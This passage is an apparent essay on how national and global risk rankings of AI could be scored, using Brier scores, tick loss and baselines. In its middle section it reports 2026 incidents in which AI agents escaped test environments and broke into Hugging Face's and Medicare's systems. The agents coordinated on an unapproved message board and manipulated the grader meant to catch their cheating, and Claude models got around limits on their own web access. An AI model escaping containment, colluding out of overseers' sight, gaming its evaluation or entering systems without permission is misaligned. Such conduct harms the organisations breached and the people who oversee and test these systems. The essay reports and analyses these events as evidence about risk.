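The Forum's general definition of a global risk requires harm on a world scale, which a defender of the survey could say is a higher bar. But nobody measures whether AI has met that bar, and much of the harm would be counted in other categories, with layoffs under unemployment and fake videos under misinformation.

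It is hard to think of an outcome that would prove the Forum's ranking of AI wrong. If AI does little or only moderate harm by January 2028, the harm falls short of the threshold and AI's 30th place on the two-year list stands. If AI causes a disaster, the Forum can point to AI's 5th place on the ten-year list, or to cyber insecurity's 6th place on the two-year list.

The NCSC's newer warning has a milder form of the same weakness. Attacks on critical infrastructure already happen, and nearly every serious attacker will probably use AI for something by 2028, so the label "AI-powered" rules out very little. The centre's 2025 judgement was much narrower because it concerned fully automated attacks, which no person steers. That judgement can be tested against events, and an event in July 2026 counted against it.

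### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents began getting out on 9 July, according to The Decoder, and over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

The best account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately were writing to one another on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

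The agents were trying to do well on a test. Cotra told Axios that even after finding the answers, they kept coordinating and began studying and manipulating the system that would score them and might catch them cheating (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the security footage.

The breach in Australia happened a month earlier, in June, but became public later. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in September, he said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He called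 the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's report of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers a larger number of smaller cases. It describes Claude models running commands on other people's servers, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that its owners had restricted, and getting around limits on their own web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", but outsiders cannot easily check this because the company withheld the organisations'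 names, partly at their request.

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases. On 30 July it reported that three of its models had compromised three organisations' systems during hacking exercises, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

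### Had the reviewers named these events?

Official reviewers partly anticipated the 2026 incidents. They had listed AI and cyberattacks many times, usually together, and had identified the vulnerability, which is badly protected computers in a world of increasingly capable AI. But they had the wrong trigger in mind, mostly picturing criminals or hostile states using AI as a weapon. In the 2026 cases, the AI agents belonged to the companies that had built them, and nobody had told the agents to attack outside organisations.

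Naming the wrong trigger matters less for some readers of a risk register than for others. An organisation that took the register's cyber entries seriously would have repaired and monitored its systems, which helps against AI agents as well as criminals. But the same entries would have given a regulator no reason to ask how AI companies isolate their test environments. Only scenarios about loss of control would have prompted that question, and those were in the other department's register.

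It is also unclear how to label the incidents. Anthropic's July cases could count as accidents, since somebody left a connection open, as cyberattacks, since the models broke into real systems, or as a loss of control. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers weren't sure when the agent in the institute's own test understood that its actions were real. The Forum could credit its respondents by filing all of these incidents under cyber insecurity (6th), while a critic could file them under AI (30th).

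The reviews did badly on timing. The Forum thought its respondents might see AI risks as relatively distant. UK officials called AI a chronic risk, and Cooper spoke of the next decade. The 2026 register came out on 14 July, one day after the end of the week of agent activity that Wijk and colleagues focused on. The Forum's respondents had made the same kind of error with trade conflict and inflation.

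The NCSC's estimate of "unlikely" is the only probability that these events bear on. The centre expected skilled people to stay involved in advanced attacks until 2027, but at Hugging Face the agents organised a break-in lasting several days with nobody directing them. One such event doesn't prove the estimate wrong, and the centre was thinking about attackers, whereas this break-in happened in a company's own test. Still, the centre deserves credit for making an estimate specific enough for events to contradict.

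The direct harm in all three cases was small, so the incidents don't refute the low two-year severity score that the average respondent gave AI. They are better evidence about how likely a worse incident is. Cotra called relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", arguing that agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months.

OpenAI's teams had the earliest warning. They noticed agents getting out of test environments as early as May, before the Medicare breach and two months before the Hugging Face breach. Most of the official response came afterwards. The White House told AI companies to secure their systems, and on 12 October the UK government announced protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

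### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Anyone who ranks AI risks over two or ten years is also making a forecast, stated or not, of how capable AI will become. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The table gives the clearest comparisons.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
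|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in hours of human work, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
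| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Date when AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

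*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. But overall progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because in March 2025 he argued that AI had a significant chance of matching human abilities by 2030, and a record of fast progress favours that argument. But he openly counts his own mistakes, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. A bigger caveat is that these forecasts are not independent tests. Models from a few companies raised all the benchmark scores over the same 18 months, so the misses, like the banking crises of 2008, are closer to one surprise than to several.

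Not every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked at predictions for the end of 2025 and found the median forecast pretty good. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters on Todd's panel, asked around the middle of that year, mostly expected less than 32% a year later. Reasonable forecasts were therefore available, but it mattered a great deal whose forecasts an official read.

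The one clear miss in Epoch's review was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model reached 82%. So the capability that forecasters most underestimated in 2025 was the one behind the incidents of 2026. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that respondents who thought trouble from AI was distant were partly making the same mistake about cyber skills as better-informed people.

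Forecasters can underestimate AI's capabilities without underestimating its harm. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Official reviews assess harm, so the record of AI forecasts gives reviewers a reason to bring dates forward, but much less reason to raise the estimated damage.

### What carries over from banks, pandemics and floods

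Reviewers of earlier dangers usually underestimated severity because they started from a mild example, as UK health officials did with MERS. The incidents of 2026 are likely to lead to the same mistake with AI, because they are recent, well documented and nearly harmless. An official writing a worst-case scenario for an AI agent out of control will probably start from the Hugging Face incident, and even doubling its damage would give a mild scenario.

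AI risk rankings also keep the misleading habit of rating dangers one at a time. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Multiplying that rate by the number of agents in use, as the Bank of England added up its banks' losses in 2007, would indicate the worst case only if each agent acted independently. At Hugging Face, more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack because they could share what they had found. The one-in-47,000 rate would also be much higher if Anthropic counted only runs that were connected to the internet by mistake.

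AI's rankings also seem to be following events. The New York Fed's AI figure was only 50% in the spring of 2026, before the disclosures, and has risen since, although AI share prices may explain some of the rise. The Forum's next edition is due in January 2027. If its respondents react as they did after Ebola and COVID-19, AI will climb a long way on the two-year list.

A jump of that kind would be easier to defend than the one for infectious diseases, which have such a long record that one more outbreak barely changes it. As far as the companies have disclosed, no AI agent had broken into an outside organisation by itself before 2026, and then several cases came to light within months. With almost no past record, the latest event should change people's estimates a lot.

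The biggest difference between AI and the earlier dangers is that AI has no long historical record. Flood planners have river levels going back centuries, but for AI agents the nearest equivalent is the companies' own logs of training and testing. METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for how often similar incidents occurred, which would give a first estimate of a base rate. That estimate would go out of date quickly because AI capabilities are changing fast. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, whereas the chance of a flood on the Rhine changes little from one year to the next.

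A yearly review is too slow for AI risks. The UK government's rolling updates to its risk register suit AI better, provided that the government receives the evidence.

In 2026, governments often learned of AI incidents late. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, which the prime minister said took "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that point to delays within the government as well.

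Central banks have faced gaps in their information too, but bank supervisors can order a bank to hand over its books. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI as guests, and OpenAI decided what to redact. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They don't think it deceived them, but Cotra told Axios there was no way to confirm this.

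Governments have one source of their own in the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models itself and saw unauthorised actions at first hand in August. Health ministries had no comparable way to study a virus that did not exist yet. In most other cases, officials depend on what the companies publish. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its own safety policy, which is more often than any national risk register appears. But in these reports the company is describing its own failures, so it has the same temptation to reassure that central banks had when they described their own banks.

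## How a risk ranking can be scored

Companies that report on their own AI models have a reason to play down trouble, and so do governments that report on their own preparations. Readers can allow for this only if somebody checks old estimates against events, and few official bodies do. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) points out that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they don't know what mistakes they tend to make. The World Economic Forum looked back over its record in 2025, but it picked the examples itself.

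The arithmetic of scoring is simple. Most of the work goes into writing questions that will turn out to have an answer.

### Turning a category into questions

An entry such as "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" can hardly turn out wrong, so nobody can score it as it stands. Reviewers could produce a score in five steps.

1. Break the category into events, each with a threshold and a deadline.
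2. Name a judge who had no part in the review, and publish the rules for doubtful cases.
3. Collect a probability for each event and a range for the damage.
4. Fix the baselines, the simple rules that the review has to beat, before anyone knows the outcome.
5. After the deadline, publish every estimate with its result, including the embarrassing ones and those the judge could not decide.

One part of the AI category is the danger that AI agents will break into computer systems nobody meant them to enter. Reviewers could estimate how much the worst such incident of 2027–28 will cost. The probabilities below are invented.

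| Worst break-in by an AI agent, 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one incident, at any cost | 0.95 |
| Costs at least £1 million | 0.5 |
| Costs at least £100 million | 0.1 |
| Costs at least £10 billion | 0.01 |

The National Audit Office could appoint a panel of three people as the judge, since the department that keeps the UK's AI risk register shouldn't judge its own work. The panel would count a break-in if no person intended the agent to enter that organisation's systems. The cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would count under this rule, and the panel wouldn't have to decide whether they were accidents, attacks or a loss of control. It would rule in mid-2029, six months after the deadline, because incidents can come to light months after they happen, as the Medicare breach did.

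An incident that costs at least £100 million also costs at least £1 million, so the probabilities must not rise from one row to the next as the cost threshold increases. If they do, the reviewers have contradicted themselves, and readers can spot the error on the day of publication.

Experts are willing to answer questions of this kind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 people from 37 countries estimated the probability of each level of harm from each AI risk over five years, under two scenarios. The researchers described the levels in terms of physical harm, damaged infrastructure, lost money, and harm to things like rights and democracy. Judges will find the last kind the hardest, because people who agree on what a £100 million loss is can still disagree about whether a democracy has suffered serious damage.

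Scoring also depends on who supplies the measure, because a company can drop a measure it created. The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, included a question on whether OpenAI would report a system with a cybersecurity risk of medium or higher, before safeguards, by 31 December 2025. That question had a threshold, a date and a place to look up the result. But a similar question about how well OpenAI's models can persuade people could not be scored, because OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025, as Epoch AI reported.

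The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, made a subtler mistake with its panel of AI experts. It asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the institute had never asked for that probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to disagree, would give the same answer as one who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

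Reviewers should also write the numbers down themselves. According to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, when people inferred probabilities from the wording of intelligence reports, their numbers correlated strongly with their own opinions. A score based on such numbers would partly measure the readers' opinions.

### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

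Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of events, p is the probability of each, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. The skill score compares the review with a baseline:

Skill = 1 − (Brier score of the review ÷ Brier score of the baseline)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means the review did no better than the baseline, and a negative number means it did worse.

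Discrimination can be measured by pairing every event that happened with every event that didn't, and finding the share of pairs in which the one that happened had the higher probability. A tie counts as half. Correa and colleagues used this measure, called the "area under the curve", for the tone of stability reports.

Suppose a review covers five risks, of which the first two occur. The baseline gives each risk a probability of 0.2.

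| Risk | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Squared gap, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.2 | No | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.1 | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The review's Brier score is 0.14 against the baseline's 0.28, so its skill is about 0.50. The review put all six pairs (A and B, each against C, D and E) in the right order, so its discrimination is perfect.

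Halving every probability, to 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, keeps the order the same and discrimination perfect, but the Brier score worsens to 0.25 and skill drops to about 0.12. A government that relied on the halved probabilities would have thought A unlikely, when the original ones made it more likely than not. Both sets produce the same ranking, A to E, so a ranking published without probabilities cannot show whether its compilers were calibrated.

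This happens with real forecasts too. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares the predictions of scientists running medical trials with the results. The scientists' discrimination was a decent 0.77 when they predicted whether a trial would meet its main goal. But they expected success about 60% of the time and got it 43% of the time, and their Brier score of 0.25 was no better than if they had given every trial a 50% chance. They were much worse at predicting whether a trial would close on time, which they gave a 72% chance on average and which happened in 13% of cases.

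### Scoring the severity

For damage, reviewers can state an amount that they expect the cost to stay below in, for example, nine cases out of ten. Tick loss measures how good that estimate was:

If the damage y is above the estimate q: tick loss = τ × (y − q)

If it is at or below the estimate: tick loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y)

τ (tau) is the share of cases that should stay below the estimate, here 0.9. A lower total is better. An underestimate adds nine times as much to the total as an overestimate of the same size, but exaggerating still doesn't improve the score on average.

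Suppose ten incidents occur, of which nine cost £4 million each and one costs £30 million. A reviewer who estimated £10 million loses 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on each small incident and 0.9 × 20 = 18 on the large one, for a total of 23.4. A reviewer who estimated £100 million to be cautious would lose 93.4, and one who estimated £1 million, perhaps to avoid causing alarm, would lose 50.4.

A second estimate at τ = 0.5, the median damage, gives readers a range. The UK register's reasonable worst-case scenarios can't be scored this way yet, because officials haven't said how often they expect damage to exceed them. ECB researchers used tick loss to test their newspaper-based indicator of triggers, so at least one publisher of a risk review already has people who can calculate it.

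### Which baseline to beat

The choice of baseline can decide the result. In the example above, the halved probabilities comfortably beat the flat baseline of 0.2. But two of the five risks happened, so a critic might say afterwards that the baseline should have been 0.4, which scores 0.24 and narrowly beats the halved probabilities. Nobody could have known the 0.4 in advance, so reviewers should publish the baseline along with the forecasts.

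Simple forecasting rules are hard to beat. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did far better than educated members of the public but worse than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of all forecasts did much better than individuals and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

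The institute attributes this to the many questions that concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Official risk reviews also contain many items of both kinds.

For the AI break-ins, suppose that no incident in 2025–26 cost as much as £1 million. A no-change rule might then give a 95% chance to another break-in and a 5% chance to each of the costlier levels. If the worst incident of 2027–28 costs £30 million, the reviewers score 0.07 and the rule scores 0.23, so the reviewers do much better. If the worst incident again costs less than £1 million, the reviewers still score 0.07 but the rule scores under 0.01. The result of one round would therefore mostly reflect whether the period was quiet, and the reviewers' score won't mean much until there have been several rounds. The reviewers should also be compared with a trend rule, because AI capabilities have been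 growing so fast.

This year, AI forecasts became another baseline that is easy to obtain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters on a standard test. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' own answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a direct contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

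A government could run such a system on its own register before publishing it. If officials with classified information can't do better than a commercial program that uses news reports, they should find out why.

The AI baseline is weakest on questions about AI. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics). AI solved one in September.

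### Twenty quiet years

The dangers that matter most in a risk register are also the hardest to score. Suppose one official puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year, another puts it at 5%, and twenty years pass without one. The chance of that is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if the first official is right, and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, if the second is. The evidence therefore favours 1% by a factor of 82 ÷ 36, or about 2.3. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would now be about 70% sure of the lower one, but a disaster in the twenty-first year would make 5% the more likely figure. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 1% would take more than seventy years without a disaster.

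No scoring rule can get around this, because the evidence isn't there. Reviewers can look for more evidence in other places, though.

Evaluators can pool results across countries and years. Thirty countries over twenty years make 600 country-years, in which a 1% annual risk should occur about six times and a 5% risk about thirty times, so the two would be hard to confuse. But this works only if disasters in different countries are fairly independent, and banking crises are not. Pooling the many different risks in one likelihood band of a register partly avoids this problem. Pooling helps less with AI, because organisations in every country use models from the same few companies.

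They can also score precursors, meaning events that are more common than the disaster and make it more likely. The best example is the work on AI and biological weapons, which shows how much depends on the choice of precursor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

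On that evidence, the experts should have raised their estimate fivefold. In a more practical test, a non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three were completed by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI models, so the AI made no measurable difference. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, and virologists predicted 40%. People who knew the field had therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a test but overestimated what novices could do with its help.

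When the forecasters learned the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what would change their minds. The median forecast would be 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. Official reviewers would also benefit from publishing in advance how far each result would move their estimate, because they then couldn't quietly dismiss an awkward result as irrelevant afterwards.

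### If this shock, then losses of this size

Much of what central banks publish is conditional. A stress test, for example, estimates how much banks will lose if house prices fall by a given amount. Judges can score that estimate with tick loss when the condition is met and set it aside when it isn't. The central bank therefore never has to forecast the shock, which its staff say they can't do, but its reassurances are still tested whenever a shock occurs.

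The condition needs careful wording. The Bank of England's 2018 estimate for pension funds stopped at a rise of 100 basis points, so no row applied to the much larger jump of September 2022. A last row for "100 or more" would have solved that. The Bank would also have needed to include collateral on loans, because it had counted only collateral on derivatives. A judge who compared the estimate with the actual collateral demands on derivatives might have given the Bank a good mark even though the funds needed a rescue.

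An AI risk register could state that if an AI agent breaks into a hospital group's systems, there is a one-in-ten chance that repairs and cancelled treatment will cost more than £50 million (an invented figure). Break-ins are more common than catastrophes, so there might be enough cases within a few years to score the severity estimate, even if the worst case never happens.

Conditional forecasts can mislead anyone who uses them to choose a policy. In Alexander's example, the economy might do badly after one party wins an election because a bad economy helped it win. The forecast "if they win, the economy will be worse" would then be accurate, but it would not be evidence about the effects of the party's policies. Likewise, regulators may order AI companies to isolate their test environments only after a terrible year, so incidents could be frequent after such an order even if it works. A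 review that uses conditional statements to recommend an action needs a separate argument that the action causes the difference.

AI systems are also less reliable baselines for conditional questions. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI systems had improved but were probably still behind the best superforecasters.

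### Where people have already kept score

The closest precedent for an official body comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied the reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts put a number on most of their unconditional forecasts, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Two outside experts then looked up what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

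The reports contained 3,881 judgements. About 60% were unconditional forecasts, 15% were conditional forecasts, and the rest were explanations of events. Mandel and Barnes did not score the conditional forecasts. Of the 1,943 forecasts with numerical probabilities, about a fifth had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had worded them too loosely. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 remained.

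The forecasts scored very well. Discrimination was 0.94, so an event that happened almost always had a higher probability than one that didn't. The Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a constant forecast equal to the actual frequency of events, which could be known only in hindsight. That gives a skill score of about 0.69. When Mandel and Barnes included the unclear outcomes with partial credit, the Brier score rose only to 0.090.

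The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When they gave something a 75% chance, 90% would have been closer to the truth. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each stated number to a more extreme point on the analysts' own scale cut the average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, of which only 2,013 were clear enough to score, and again found good but underconfident forecasting.

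Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against reading too much into the Canadian scores. Over half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather hardly changes, can get a good Brier score without much skill. Also, 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, whereas Tetlock's earlier research had found that political experts did badly over five years or more. The UK register covers the next five years and the Forum the next ten, so both fall in this harder range.

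Tetlock and Mellers had their own evidence from a forecasting tournament. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, paid five university groups to forecast the answers to hundreds of questions, such as whether navies would clash in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that the group with the best Brier score won. That group used volunteers from around the world, and its best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods.

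People have scored AI forecasts for a shorter time, with worse results. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. An average over all topics would have hidden both biases, so a review should publish its scores by subject.

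The most relevant questions for a risk register are those about danger. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium, 65% that it would do so for models acting autonomously, and 30% that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. All three happened. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions about one company are a small sample, but the largest error was on the most serious danger. Todd similarly found that most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

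A long deadline can make a poor forecast look good. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The squared gap between that forecast and the outcome is 0.16, which looks good, but the event came about fourteen years before the deadline. Asking for the probability by 2027, 2030 and 2040 would have exposed the error in timing. Official reviewers particularly need questions with several dates because they were late on trade wars, inflation and AI incidents.

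Grading predictions that were made without probabilities is better than not grading them. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But without probabilities, nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. It would be excellent if the forecasters had given each prediction a 30% chance, and poor if they had been nearly sure of them all.

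A forecast can get two different scores if its published version differs from the model behind it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, checked how fast AI was gaining the ability to complete long coding tasks. It reports that progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the model the team had built in April 2025, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. An official body should decide in advance to score the published version.

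### Objections to keeping score

Officials might game the score by filling the list with easy questions. The skill score removes most of the benefit, because the baseline also does well on them, and outsiders could choose some of the questions. Officials also can't expect to gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe. An official who believes that a danger has a 30% chance and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 10% to sound calm raises the expected score to 0.25. There shouldn't be a prize for the single best score, because it would give officials a reason to misstate their probabilities in the hope of a lucky win.

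Graders could also cheat. Eli Lifland, who made the rulings and chose the scoring method for the 2025 AI survey, promised to stay anonymous on its leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Reviewers of national risks would do better to separate forecasting from grading completely.

A more serious worry is that officials will become less candid. If they expect newspapers to print their worst miss, they may refuse to give numbers or give only safe ones. Tetlock and Mellers describe how, when politicians punish analysts for each mistake, the analysts raise the alarm more readily after a miss and less readily after a false alarm, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. The Canadian analysts, who had to defend their forecasts to managers, were too cautious on the questions that mattered most.

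The analysts did write down their probabilities, but they kept them out of the finished reports, and the scores were published years later for the unit as a whole. A central bank could similarly lodge its probabilities with an auditor and publish them after three years, when they could no longer start a bank run. Scoring the institution on dozens of forecasts would also make any single miss less frightening. Forecasters would probably still be somewhat less bold. Mandel and Barnes's correction shows that an institution can measure this timidity and adjust for it, but only if it has kept a record of its forecasts.

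Fell and colleagues object that a warning can also prompt action that prevents the crisis it predicted. Reviewers can deal with this by stating the probability on the assumption that policy stays as it is, and by naming the action that would change it. For example, a review might warn of "a 20% chance of a major bank failing within two years, unless regulators raise capital requirements by two percentage points." A judge can set this warning aside if regulators do that, and score it otherwise. Reviewers need to name the action beforehand because some regulator always does something, which officials could otherwise use to excuse every false alarm.

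A good average score may hide a terrible miss. The Brier score penalizes a false alarm and a missed disaster equally if the forecasts were equally far from the outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers joke that analysts whose only mistake was missing the Third World War shouldn't expect public acclaim. Reviewers can publish separate scores for the most severe events and name each one that was missed. They could also weight the questions by severity, but they would have to fix the weights in advance to keep people from arguing about the weights instead of the forecasts.

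The hardest objection to answer is that scoring will draw attention away from risks that can't be scored. Lost trust in institutions has no obvious threshold for deciding whether it has happened, and no one would be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it came true. If ministers learn to trust only the entries with a track record, they may fund flood walls and neglect the rest. One reply is to keep the unscored risks in their own section of the review, with the reasoning explained, so that readers don't mistake a missing score for a low risk.

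So far, the evidence doesn't support using scores on ordinary questions to decide whose judgement to trust on extreme ones. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The next large batch of questions from that tournament will have answers in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years instead of two or three.
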